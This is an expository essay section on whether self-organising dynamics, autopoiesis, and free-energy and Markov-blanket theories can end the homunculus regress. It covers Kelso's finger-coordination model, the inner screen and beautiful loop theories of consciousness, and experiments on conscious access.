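The neuroscientist Scott Kelso applied these ideas to human movement. *The existential realities of dancing* quotes his account of a winter night in 1980 when he remembered the telephone directory slogan "Let your fingers do the walking" and used the index and middle fingers of both hands as four walking legs.

The laboratory version uses only the index fingers. A person wags them in time with a metronome in one of two patterns. In the in-phase pattern, the fingers move towards each other and then apart. In the anti-phase pattern, they move in the same direction, like windscreen wipers. Kelso (2025) lists four findings in *The motionable mind*. At a slow pace, people can keep up either pattern, depending on how they began. As the metronome speeds up, anti-phase movement suddenly gives way to in-phase movement. People who begin in-phase don't switch. When the metronome slows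 down, those who switched stay in-phase.

In 1985 Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described all this with one equation:

dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, 0° when they move in-phase and 180° when they move in anti-phase. The left side is the speed at which φ changes. The first term always pushes φ towards 0°. The second pushes it towards 0° or 180°, whichever is nearer. Moving faster lowers *b* relative to *a*, which weakens the second push.

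Suppose the fingers slip slightly out of anti-phase, by an angle *x*. The sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle itself (in radians), so near 180° the equation becomes:

d*x*/dt = (*a* − 4*b*)*x*

If *b*/*a* is above 0.25, the bracket is negative and the slip shrinks, but below 0.25 the slip grows until the fingers are in-phase. Near 0°, both terms shrink any slip, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed.

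The table shows what happens to a 10° slip if *a* is 1 per second. The last column is calculated from the point between the two patterns where the pushes cancel, at cos φ = −*a*/4*b*.

| *b*/*a* | Size of a 10° slip one second later | Slip beyond which the fingers go in-phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1° | 71° |
| 0.5 | 4° | 60° |
| 0.3 | 8° | 34° |
| 0.2 | 12° | any slip |

Nerves and muscles are noisy, so the fingers are always slipping a little. As they speed up, they take longer to recover from each slip, and a smaller slip is enough to switch them to in-phase movement. The equation also explains why slowing down doesn't undo the switch. Anti-phase movement becomes stable again, but by then the fingers are in-phase, which is stable too, and nothing moves them out of it.

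Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, contrast this with the idea that the brain stores a program for each pattern and changes programs at a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. That idea gives no reason to expect instability before the change. The equation predicts that just before the switch, the movement will become more variable and take longer to recover from a nudge, and experiments confirmed both predictions. Someone could propose a program that becomes unstable near its limit, but only after seeing the results.

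Neither finger controls the switch, since φ is a property of the pair. But a controller somewhere in the brain could still be making both fingers move as the equation describes. Pairs of people provide better evidence, because they share no brain area that could send commands to both. Fuchs and Kelso report that the equation also describes two people who move while watching each other, and *Multistability and metastability* adds people moving with an avatar and riders on horses. One person's hands may still depend on a controller, but the two patterns and the switch between them don't require one.

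### Puppets that move the puppeteer

Kelso quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who said that we are coming to understand the puppet and the strings but know nothing about the puppeteer. *Self-organization and circular causation as synergetic foundations of social interaction* reproduces a passage with the answer from synergetics, which is that the puppeteers are order parameters, the few quantities, such as φ, that describe a pattern as a whole. Order parameters determine how the individual parts move, which Haken called enslavement, and the parts acting together determine the order parameters. He called this two-way influence circular causality.

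An audience that claps raggedly sometimes falls into a common beat, though no one person sets it. Each person adjusts to the beat of the hall, which consists only of everyone's claps.

It is unclear what it means for the beat to act on the people who produce it. In *How causal is "circular causality"?*, Schmietendorf (2026) traces some of the appeal of such explanations to the idea of downward causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts. Philosophers dispute this idea, at least as a claim about what exists and not just a way of describing things. For example, the position of each finger in its cycle determines φ, so it is hard to see what φ could do to the fingers that the fingers, and the nerves connecting them, are not already doing.

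A more modest reading avoids the problem. Each finger responds to what the other did a moment earlier, and φ is a convenient summary. This is a harmless causal loop, like the unit that excites itself, and it is enough to explain the switch without an inner agent or the words "enslave" and "puppeteer". Haken went further and proposed that thoughts are order parameters. On the modest reading, a thought would then be a pattern of neural activity, not something that watches or directs neurons. That may be true, but the finger experiments give us little reason to believe it, since φ, unlike a thought, isn't about anything.

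### A cell that makes its own boundary

Unlike the fingers, which would exist whether or not they moved together, the parts of a living cell depend on the whole for their existence. The membrane keeps the cell's chemicals concentrated enough to react, and the reactions make the molecules of the membrane. If the membrane bursts, the chemicals drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis, the idea that Cariani and Baker later applied to nerve signals. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, autopoiesis extended circular causality from feedback to a closed organisation of material production.

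The membrane and the reactions depend on each other, but this is another harmless loop because the dependence runs over time. The reactions use food from outside to repair the membrane, which then supports later reactions. Since the cell also inherited its first membrane from the cell that divided to produce it, it needs no internal builder.

In a 1991 essay, "Organism: A Meshwork of Selfless Selves", Varela extended the idea to minds. Seen from outside, an insect colony behaves as a unit with purposes, but its behaviour comes from many insects responding to one another, with none in charge. Varela thought that a person's self is similarly a coherent pattern that seems to have a centre, although we would find none if we looked. He called such a self "selfless" or "virtual", but still thought it useful, because other people and things interact with the pattern as a whole.

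The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, developed the link between life and mind in *Mind in Life* (2007). Their approach, enactivism, treats thinking and perceiving as things an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, not as the construction of an inner picture. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing keeps itself going, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
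2. It can fail to do this, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad.
3. It responds to things according to their value for it. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food only in relation to an organism that can use it.
4. So it has a point of view from which things have significance, and this is already a simple type of mind.

Critics mostly dispute the fourth step. A plant wilts without water, so water is good for the plant, but it doesn't obviously follow that water means anything to the plant. Enactivists reply that a car needs oil only because people want it to run, whereas a plant's needs are its own. That is a real difference, but a thing can have a good of its own without any grasp of what is good for it.

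The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps itself going or dies. Self-production alone therefore doesn't explain how conditions could be better or worse for a cell that is still alive. He added the requirement that the organism monitor how close it is to its limits and act accordingly. The word "monitor" can hide a homunculus, but in the gut bacterium *E. coli* we can replace it with a description of the mechanism. The bacterium swims in straight runs and now and then tumbles to face a random direction. Chemical tags on its receptors lag a few seconds behind the current level of sugar, so the receptors' activity reflects whether the level is rising. If it is, the next tumble comes later, and the cell drifts towards the sugar without any part of it having to know what sugar is.

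This explanation helps avoid the regress, but it makes the fourth step harder to defend. The better we understand the tags and tumbles, the less the bacterium's point of view seems to add to our explanation of them. Enactivists can reply that the point of view belongs to the whole cell, as digestion belongs to the whole animal. A critic will ask what the cell does because it has a point of view, beyond what we have just described.

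*Genealogies of organizational closure* states the step from life to mind more bluntly, as three equations. Mind equals circular causality in a closed organisation of production, life equals the same thing, and therefore life equals mind. The argument works only if having a mind requires nothing more than this organisation, which the critics deny.

In 2007, Thompson didn't think that self-production was enough for experience. He doubted that a single cell has the pre-reflective self-awareness that phenomenologists describe, which seemed to him to need a nervous system. Varela's later programme of neurophenomenology paired trained people's reports of their experience with recordings of their brains. Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*, object that this still treats mind and brain as two things to be correlated. They prefer a view taken from Spinoza, that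 experience and a certain type of brain activity are the same thing under two descriptions. This identity would leave no gap between the two to explain, but, like the identities in other theories of consciousness, it needs some support beyond the correlations.

### A coordination layer

Daniel applies self-organisation directly to the brain's supposed executive. Daniel (2026), in *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism*, proposes that electrical rhythms coordinate cells throughout the brain, and more loosely throughout the body. Slower rhythms mostly link large networks, and faster ones mostly link neighbouring cells. Theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles a second, can join distant regions for a task. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12, keep a network working together, and gamma waves, above 30, coordinate small circuits. (Daniel also treats each group of cells as having a statistical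 boundary, or Markov blanket.)

On this account, what psychologists call executive function is a pattern of coordination rather than the output of a controlling region. Daniel cites a study in which harder tasks weakened short-range alpha connections at the front of the brain, while theta and fast alpha waves at the front became more closely aligned with those further back. This fits the proposal, but we would also expect it if a controller at the front had to communicate more with other regions on harder tasks. Daniel adds that aligned rhythms may be a result of communication between areas rather than the means of it.

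Daniel then raises the regress by asking what coordinates the theta waves at the front of the brain, if they coordinate the alpha waves at the back. The answer is that the question wrongly assumes a chain of command, when "there was never a controller to begin with". The two rhythms are aspects of one pattern, just as the phase difference between two moving fingers belongs to neither finger.

This answer is possible, but it doesn't need to rule out every controller, because a mindless one wouldn't start a regress. If theta waves did turn out to drive alpha waves, we could explain the theta waves by cells and their connections, without a homunculus.

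For the fingers, Haken, Kelso and Bunz wrote an equation from which we can derive when the switch will occur and what will happen just before it. Daniel offers no such equation for the two rhythms, so we can't work out which pattern they will form, or why. Daniel considers a related objection, that the "coordination layer" may be a description rather than an explanation, and replies that the phrase is shorthand for relationships that researchers can measure and disturb. That makes the claim testable, but researchers would still need to explain the relationships they measured.

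Daniel also asks how a brain process for inhibition could "know" what to inhibit, and says the question no longer arises on the new account. But we still need to explain why people ignore some things and not others, and the models of learned gating at least give an answer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* compares explaining a mind by a smaller mind to a recipe for cake that lists cake among its ingredients. Like Daniel, it places the mind in a whole network rather than in any single part. But this doesn't improve the explanation, which also needs to describe components that are not themselves minds.

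Daniel may reintroduce the homunculus by describing executive function as "the detection and then enactment of mental possibilities" in a "virtual space" that no observation of the body can reveal. We can ask what detects the possibilities. With the bacterium, we could replace "monitor" with a description of tags and tumbles. We can't replace "detection" in the same way, because Daniel holds that what happens in the virtual space can't be derived from any description of the cells.

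The proposal makes risky predictions about rhythms and thought. Many rhythms persist under general anaesthesia, which seems to be a counterexample. Daniel replies that they no longer fit together properly. Under deep propofol anaesthesia, for example, faster waves are strongest at the peaks of slower ones instead of at the troughs. If so, restoring the normal arrangement should restore some mental function, even if the rhythms get no stronger. It would count against the theory if healthy rhythms returned without the abilities that supposedly depend on them, or if a drug or training improved an ability but left the rhythms unchanged. These tests could show whether rhythms are necessary for thought, but not whether anything controls them.

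### Where do the instructions come from?

The volunteers' fingers in Kelso's experiment may switch patterns without a command, but the experiment still involves outside direction. Someone sets the metronome and tells the volunteers what to do, and the connections between their hands already have certain strengths.

The metronome is the least troublesome because it determines how fast the fingers move but not which pattern they adopt. Fuchs and Kelso define a control parameter as one that influences a system "in a nonspecific fashion". Turning up the heat under a pan of water makes it boil, but the flame doesn't specify how the molecules move.

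Connection strengths affect which patterns are stable, and evolution, growth and practice can explain how those strengths arise. In *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, Zanone and Kelso (1992) had five people practise a new phase difference for five days, and tested along the way which patterns their movements settled into. With practice, a phase difference of 90°, a quarter of a cycle, could become a new stable pattern. The learners had a target to aim at, but no controller inside them had to adjust the connection strengths.

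The instruction is harder to explain away. Kelso points out that his volunteers were told "Do not intervene", and were to let the pattern change if they felt it begin to. He says that letting it change is itself an intentional act, and that people who try to maintain a pattern can keep it going when it would otherwise become unstable.

An earlier experiment studied such intentions directly. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement*, asked four people to wag their fingers in one pattern and change to the other as soon as they heard a tone. Going from in-phase to anti-phase took about twice as long as going back. To model this, the researchers added the intention to the equation:

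dφ/dt = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ − *c* sin(φ − ψ)

Here ψ is the phase difference that the person intends, and *c* is the strength of the intention. They took *a* and *b* from the experiments on spontaneous switching, and chose *c* to give roughly the right switching times. The model then predicted 0.85 seconds for the change to anti-phase and 0.41 seconds for the change back.

The equation also shows how a person could hold on to a pattern. If they intend anti-phase movement, ψ is 180° and the new term becomes +*c* sin φ, which has the same effect as reducing *a* by *c*. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, so that without the intention only in-phase movement is stable. An intention of strength 0.5 raises the ratio *b*/*a* from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and both patterns are stable. Someone already moving in anti-phase could then keep it up, but someone who had slipped into in-phase movement would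 stay there despite the intention. Kelso reports that people can hold on to a pattern, but that after the switch they can't return to it at the same speed even if they want to.

In 2025 Kelso preferred to leave the equation unchanged and suppose that the person's intention changes the size of the random fluctuations. He suggests that intention is "hidden in the fluctuations". Once *b*/*a* is below 0.25, even a tiny slip grows, so smaller fluctuations could only delay the switch, whereas the added term can prevent it. Recording people who hold the pattern for a long time at high speed might therefore help decide between the two proposals.

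Neither proposal explains the intention. The older one takes ψ and *c* as given, and the newer one does not specify how the size of the fluctuations depends on the instruction. Kelso accepts that the instructions are not part of the equation's dynamics. Mangalam's alternative to internal models has the same gap, because it does not explain why someone reaches for a cup rather than the plate beside it.

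This doesn't restart the regress. An intention that acts on φ is one more influence on the fingers, and the equation doesn't require an inner agent to produce it. But the gap does limit what the finger movements can show about minds. Attneave and Dennett wanted each step of an explanation to leave something easier to explain. Here the remainder is harder, because understanding "Do not intervene" and deciding to comply takes far more intelligence than changing the rhythm of two fingers. A volunteer could have a central controller that handles the instructions and leaves the rest to the dynamics of her hands.

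Kelso has tried to explain how intentions begin. In his 2016 paper he calls self-organising systems "selfless" and asks where the agent comes in, much as Velleman asked about the standard account of action. His example is an experiment with babies three to four months old. When researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, the baby's kicking rate tripled or quadrupled within minutes, compared with babies who saw the mobile move independently of their kicks. Kelso and Fuchs modelled this with three equations, for the leg, the mobile and the coupling between them. At first the baby kicks for no particular reason. The kicks move the mobile, its movement increases the kicking, and this feedback produces a sudden change. Kelso thinks this is when the baby realises that it can make things happen.

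Kelso's account rightly starts with spontaneous kicks, which need no intention behind them, and feedback can turn these aimless kicks into ones that depend on their results. It still assumes that babies like moving mobiles, but evolution could explain that. The weak point is the word "realises". The equations describe how fast the leg and the mobile move, and they would fit just as well if the baby kicked more without realising anything. When Kelso wrote the paper, he also knew of no study that had recorded the mobile's motion, so there were no data yet on the coupling, which his explanation mainly depends on. Even if he is right about the baby, it still has much to learn before it can follow an instruction not to intervene.

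## Does the free-energy account remove the inner agent or keep one?

Kelso's equations take a person's intentions as given. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is more ambitious. He and his colleagues use it to describe perception, action and the persistence of living things in the same terms, and some of them have built theories of consciousness on it. One of these theories explicitly keeps a homunculus, and another relies on a loop.

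### Keeping surprise low

Anything that persists spends most of its time in a small range of conditions. A living fish is nearly always in water, so it is very unlikely to have the sensations of lying on a beach. In this framework, the surprise of a sensation is the negative logarithm of its probability, whether or not anyone feels surprised. Anything that persists therefore behaves as if it were keeping its surprise low.

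Surprise is often hard to calculate, because it depends on everything that could have caused the sensation. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never smaller than the surprise:

free energy = surprise + error in the current guess about the causes

The error measures how far the guess is from the one that Bayes' theorem would give. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of knocking on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Suppose that half of all melons are ripe, and that 80 per cent of ripe melons and 20 per cent of unripe ones sound resonant. A resonant sound then has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69. If a shopper hears it and still thinks the melon is as likely to be unripe as ripe, her free energy is 0.92. If she raises her estimate of ripeness to the correct 80 per cent, her free energy falls to 0.69. To lower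 it further, she has to act to get a different sensation, as a person who feels cold does by going indoors. Friston calls this combination of better guesses and action "active inference".

Nothing in the system has to calculate free energy. The claim is only that the system's inner states change in the direction that lowers it, as a ball rolls downhill without calculating the slope. Bruineberg and colleagues cite an analysis in which a Watt governor minimises free energy. The governor regulates a steam engine with spinning weights, which rise and close the valve when the engine runs too fast. So the principle doesn't require an inner agent, but it also doesn't distinguish minds from other systems.

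In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) distinguish being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor *is* a model of its surroundings, because its states match theirs. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them *has* a model. They think we can justify the stronger claim, that a system has a model, if it leads to new, testable predictions.

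Bruineberg and colleagues point out that in active inference no separate entity uses the model, although a model may seem to need a user, as a scientist's model does. Prediction and correction can both be mechanical, as they were in Lőrincz and Szirtes's loop.

### What a Markov blanket is

To apply the principle, we have to say where a thing ends and its surroundings begin. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a term he took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A set of states is a blanket if

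p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The vertical bar means "given". If we already know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, or about the outside from the inside.

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm and two neighbours, Gloria and John, who phone the owner when they hear it. Suppose the alarm rings on one day in ten. Gloria phones on 90 per cent of the days when it rings and 10 per cent of the days when it doesn't. John has tinnitus, so his figures are 90 and 20 per cent. Overall, the probability that John phones on a given day is 27 per cent. If Gloria has phoned, it rises to 55 per cent, because the alarm is more likely to be ringing. But if the owner knows that the alarm is ringing, the probability is 90 per cent whether or not Gloria has phoned. If we treat Gloria's call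 as the inside and John's as the outside, the alarm is the blanket between them.

Knowing about a third thing can also make two independent things dependent. Power surges and burglars are unrelated, but both can set off an alarm. If the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no surge makes a burglar more likely. Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider, and it cannot serve as a blanket between its causes.

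Friston divides the blanket of a living thing into sensory states, which affect the inside without being affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside without being affected by it. In a bacterium, the sugar receptors might count as sensory and the swimming machinery as active. Since the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, Friston argues that we can read the inner states as encoding a guess about what lies outside.

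### The innermost screen

*The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023, with Friston as a co-author) applies this idea to the brain. It argues that neurons, small circuits of neurons, brain regions and networks of regions each have a Markov blanket, one nested inside another. It calls the blankets screens because of a version of the free-energy principle based on quantum information theory, in which two systems take turns to "write" a string of 0s and 1s on their shared boundary and "read" what the other has written. We can describe this without either verb by saying that each system changes the boundary and the boundary changes each system.

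A person experiences only a little of what passes through these screens. Ramstead and colleagues propose that the screens that matter are those that can act on what lies outside them. Such action includes attention, which in this framework means changing the precision, or estimated reliability, of a signal. Suppose sight places a barking dog 10 degrees to the left and hearing places it 20 degrees to the left. If sight is three times as precise as hearing, the combined estimate is 12.5 degrees. If the light fails and hearing becomes three times as precise as sight, the estimate is 17.5 degrees. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that we feel our breathing but usually not our heartbeat because we can attend to the sensory effects of breathing but not to those of the heartbeat. A critic could argue the reverse, that we can't attend to the heartbeat because we don't feel it.

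The free-energy account places a densely connected group of neurons at the centre, with no further blanket inside it. It calls the group's blanket irreducible and compares the interior with the dynamic core and the global workspace. The group acts on the rest of the brain through brainstem cells that regulate arousal and attention. It can store a memory on its own screen only by acting on the levels around it and sensing the result, much as someone writes down a sentence to read it later.

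Ramstead and colleagues accept that in a real sense their hypothesis amounts to "the positing of an inner homunculus" who watches an internal screen. They call their position a "qualified Cartesianism". Descartes divided the world into thinking and extended substances, whereas they divide it into states inside a blanket and the outside states that these represent. The inside states can observe, but nothing can observe them directly.

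Irreducibility is meant to stop the regress roughly as follows.

1. One part of a system can observe another only across a blanket that separates them.
2. The innermost part has no blanket inside it.
3. So it contains no further part that observes the rest of it.

The argument is valid, and it could also explain why people can't find an observer when they look inward. On this model, the innermost states can act on other parts of the brain but can't attend to themselves, so the person can't inspect them.

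Showing that the last observer has no other observer inside it doesn't explain how it observes. Attneave and Dennett avoided this problem by making their agents simpler at each step. In the free-energy account, the innermost part has to be complex enough to coordinate bodily action and attention, so the series ends with one of its most capable members instead of its simplest.

Ramstead and colleagues could say that "observing" means only that the sensory states of a blanket change the states inside it. That would remove the mystery, but it would also make irreducibility unnecessary, because parts that merely affect one another do not form a regress of observers. Alternatively, their definition makes the innermost states indivisible only "at the scale in question". At a finer scale, those states consist of neurons with blankets of their own, so we could explain the innermost part by the simpler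 things its neurons do. The regress would then end because the parts are simple, as Attneave and Dennett thought, rather than because the last screen is indivisible.

### Is the person conscious, or only her innermost part?

Ramstead and colleagues themselves raise a further problem. If consciousness belongs to the innermost screen, why not say that the homunculus is conscious and the person is not? In principle, someone could replace everything around the innermost part with a device that did the same job, and by hypothesis the experience would stay the same.

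They distinguish what consciousness consists in from what makes it possible. The most obvious candidate for what it consists in is an irreducible, active blanket with a dense interior. The surrounding screens are necessary in a weaker sense, because a part so complex and yet indivisible could arise only within a nested structure. They add that in a universe like ours this structure is essential in practice.

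This explains why we should never expect to find the innermost part on its own, but not why the whole person is the one who is conscious. A heart is also necessary for a person's experience, but it doesn't have that experience. A better answer might follow Buehler's account of attention. A person could be conscious by means of her innermost part, just as she digests lunch by means of her stomach. But we can describe what a stomach does to food without mentioning a smaller stomach or a smaller eater. We would need a similar description of how the innermost part's activity amounts to the person's experience, and irreducibility doesn't provide one.

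### A model that feeds back into itself

Friston also co-authored a theory with no innermost screen. *A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) proposes three conditions that would allow active inference to model consciousness.

1. The system has a world model, which determines what it can know or act on.
2. Possible interpretations compete to enter this model, and the winners are those that fit together and reduce uncertainty over the long term.
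3. The system continually shares the resulting model throughout its own hierarchy of processing.

They write that, because of the third condition, the world model "contains the knowledge that it exists", and they call this epistemic depth. In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen says that epistemic depth is meant to explain how we know that we know, and that the theory's name is a play on Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop*.

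An interpretation could win the competition without a judge, by having high precision and by exciting, and being excited by, the parts of the current model that it fits. The person would then see a handle, a spout and a hollow body as one teapot without anything in her choosing to put them together. organism.earth's *All quotes from Ruben Laukkonen's* collects passages from an early version of the paper, in which the whole field of experience is, like the teapot, a single thing inferred from many parts. On that account, such a unified model is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient until the system feeds it back through the levels that produced it.

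The feedback is a harmless causal loop, because the model at one moment affects the processing that produces the next. But the theory also includes what Laukkonen and colleagues call a hyper-model, which encodes and controls the precision of signals at every level. Because it tracks the whole system, it looks like a new observer, which raises the question of what tracks the hyper-model. Laukkonen and colleagues could answer that nothing has to. As in the example of the dog, if vision becomes unreliable at dusk, the hyper-model could give less weight to visual signals and more to sounds, which would change what the person perceives and does. It would then be a mindless central controller, like a thermostat but with more settings.

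Treating the hyper-model as a set of adjustable weights removes the observer, but makes it harder to see where the knowledge comes from. A town map can include a picture of the notice board it hangs on without knowing that it exists. The looping model differs from the map because its information about itself changes what it does next. That may be enough for access, but it doesn't give the model a grasp of itself as itself, which the Heidelberg philosophers required.

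Laukkonen and colleagues can say that they never promised this. They distinguish their loop from self-consciousness, and according to the collected passages the simplest awareness needs no first-person perspective, self-model or agency. This avoids the Heidelberg objection, but if the model knows that it exists without representing itself as "I", we need another account of what that knowledge consists in. "Recurrent sharing" is not enough, because it could take place without any knowledge. Laukkonen says that formalizing the loop is a challenge. *Awareness of being* offers one possible ingredient, attention directed at the system's own modes of attending, but describes the connection as speculative.

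The collected passages also discuss an AI with such a loop. According to these passages, it would insist that it exists and knows its own knowing, and we would have to call it conscious, at least to the extent that we attribute consciousness to one another. But what people say isn't our only reason for attributing consciousness to them. We also share a type of body and brain with them, and each of us knows from our own case that a brain of this type can produce experience. If Graziano is right, a system could also insist that it has experience because of a simplified model of its own attention, so its insistence wouldn't show that it met the third condition.

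Laukkonen thinks each condition could be refuted, although the loop is the hardest to test. His evidence for the loop is that communication between brain regions breaks down under anaesthesia and when experienced meditators briefly lose consciousness. We would expect this if the loop were necessary, but also if the workspace theory were true, so the evidence doesn't favour a model that knows itself over one that the brain merely broadcasts.

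### Whose boundary is it?

The inner screen model depends on a fact about where the brain's blankets are. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that statistics alone cannot establish such a fact. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a statistician decide which variables to consult, from "Friston blankets", which supposedly mark real boundaries such as the one between an organism and its world. They compare confusing the two to treating the contour lines on a map as features of the landscape.

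One objection to treating a Markov blanket as an agent's boundary uses the knee-jerk reflex as its main example. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate them. The blanket of a variable includes its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. So the blanket of the brain's command includes the hammer, which would make the doctor's instrument part of the patient's boundary. A more detailed model would include the tendon, which the hammer strikes and which then sends a signal to the spine. Adding the tendon takes the hammer out of the blanket, but this supports the objection, because the boundary has moved although nothing has changed in the patient.

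They find similar choices in Friston's 2013 simulation, which he used to show blankets emerging in a "primordial soup" of particles. He picked the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and traced the blanket from there. He counted electrochemical influences between particles as connections but not ordinary mechanical forces, and a different threshold for a connection would have given a different network.

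If the number of Markov blankets in the brain depends on which variables a scientist includes, so does whether the innermost blanket contains another. The regress of observers would then end where the scientist stopped dividing the brain into blankets.

Ramstead, first author of the inner screen paper, had already replied to Bruineberg and colleagues in *The empire strikes back* (2021). He argues that there is only one type of blanket, whose properties depend on the setting, just as 1 has a next number among the whole numbers but not among the real numbers. He adds that the free-energy principle is physics, not metaphysics, and is compatible with treating scientific models as useful fictions. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a Friston blanket includes further assumptions about which states may influence which, so it isn't just Pearl's idea in a new setting.

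The appeal to useful fictions may protect the principle, but it doesn't suit the inner screen model, on which consciousness is a property of a certain kind of blanket. A person's headache doesn't depend on whether a scientist finds it convenient to describe her brain as having such a blanket. Seth and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which a scientist starts with a blanket as a tool and adds detail about mechanisms, such as how a cell produces its membrane, until the model is meant to describe a real boundary. This is reasonable, though the explanation may then come mostly from the added detail.

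Another reply is to let the data determine the boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that labels each element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in its environment, and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, whose boundary moves, and of a simulated cell. The algorithm gives the modeller less freedom to choose the boundary, but it still favours the simplest overall description, and Beck and Ramstead want its results to agree largely with human intuition. They concede that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system in two.

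Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested whether an obvious boundary is a Markov blanket. In a simulated chemical reaction, spots form, compete for a substance they need, divide and die. Pearson took the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket and compared the concentration inside the spot with that in a ring around it. The dependence between the two was 0.075, on a measure that is zero when they are independent. If the flow were a blanket, conditioning on it should have lowered the dependence to about zero, but the dependence rose to 0.130. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so it is a collider, and conditioning on a collider can make its causes more dependent. Conditioning on the concentration at the edge instead lowered the dependence only to 0.061. A band of surroundings about as thick as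 the spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay beyond, but Pearson notes that any short-range field would do the same, so this is no evidence that the spots infer anything.

Pearson used averages of the inside and outside, so some other division of the full system might still satisfy the formula. A defender can also loosen the requirement. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on another critique of blankets, argues that essentially all systems with enough dimensions have blankets "in the appropriate sense", which includes soft ones that don't completely separate the inside from the outside. But if blankets are that common, we learn less about a brain by finding one in it.

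*A Matter of Time* (2026) reverses the order of explanation by grounding agency in organisational closure and treating Markov blankets as a way of redescribing that closure. A cell would then have a real boundary because its membrane and its reactions maintain each other, and a blanket might summarise that fact. Defenders of the inner screen could look for something similar in the brain, such as evidence that the innermost group of neurons maintains itself as a unit. If they found it, their model would rest on a self-sustaining loop and would no longer need the statistical boundary to show where the series of observers ends.

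## What do experiments show about self-sustaining activity and consciousness?

A self-sustaining loop could end the regress in theory without existing in anyone's brain, or it could exist there and have nothing to do with experience. To test whether such loops matter, some researchers study the content of consciousness, comparing brain activity when a person sees a picture with activity when she misses it. Others study its level, comparing people who are awake with people in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers also study people with brain damage to learn what consciousness can survive.

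### All or nothing

*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* simulates a network that, like the self-exciting unit described earlier, has a threshold. The network's sudden ignition depends on its loops. Disabling the connections that carry signals back from higher areas to lower ones prevented ignition, and activity then lasted only in proportion to the stimulus. When these connections were only weakened, a stimulus had to last longer to ignite the network. So if ignition makes a content conscious, the same faint stimulus should produce a strong late response on some trials and hardly any on others.

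One test uses the attentional blink, in which people busy with one target in a rapid stream often miss a second that follows shortly after. Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Sylvain Baillet concluded from such an experiment in 2005 that people's ratings of how visible the second target was fell into two clusters, as did the size of the late brain waves it evoked (quoted in a lecture, Dehaene 2026).

In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) showed 12 people a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a ring of letters that could mask it. They varied the visibility of the digit by starting the mask between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit first appeared. Participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how clearly they had seen it. When the delay rose from 33 to 66 milliseconds, their ratings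 went from mostly "not seen" to mostly "seen". Scalp electrodes picked up considerable activity in visual areas in the first 250 milliseconds, even when people didn't see the digit. After about 270 milliseconds, activity across frontal, parietal and temporal areas followed the same steep curve as the ratings. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people compared the digit with 5 better than chance even when they denied seeing it, much as people with blindsight do.

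A steep curve in the averages doesn't prove that single responses are all or nothing, because a graded response could also rise steeply near the threshold. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* that the two possibilities differ in how much the response varies from trial to trial. Suppose the response is always either 0 or 10. If a person hears a faint sound half the time, the standard deviation of the response is 5. If she hears it on one trial in 50, or on all but one in 50, it is only 1.4. All-or-nothing responses therefore vary most at the threshold, and there is no reason to expect graded responses to do the same.

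In one experiment, 20 people wearing 64 electrodes heard vowels in continuous noise. In one session they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was, and in another they did unrelated tasks while the same sounds played. In the first session, the brain's response to the same sound varied most from trial to trial when the sound was near the threshold of hearing, but only from 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound. This is the pattern expected if each sound either triggers the late activity or doesn't. The same all-or-none split appeared in the session without a listening task, where the late activity predicted what people said they were aware of when the experimenters interrupted them at random.

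A loop that amplifies its own activity would produce this pattern, but so would a one-way mechanism with a threshold, like a mousetrap that either springs or doesn't. The duration of the activity is better evidence for a loop. Sergent and colleagues trained a program to recognise the pattern of activity at one moment and tested it at others. Early patterns lasted about 50 milliseconds each, while patterns after 250 milliseconds lasted about 200 milliseconds. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys also point to feedback. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a mask shortens or interrupts the late activity that a picture evokes but leaves the first feedforward sweep largely unaffected. None of this shows that the late activity is the experience, since it could also be a result of the experience.

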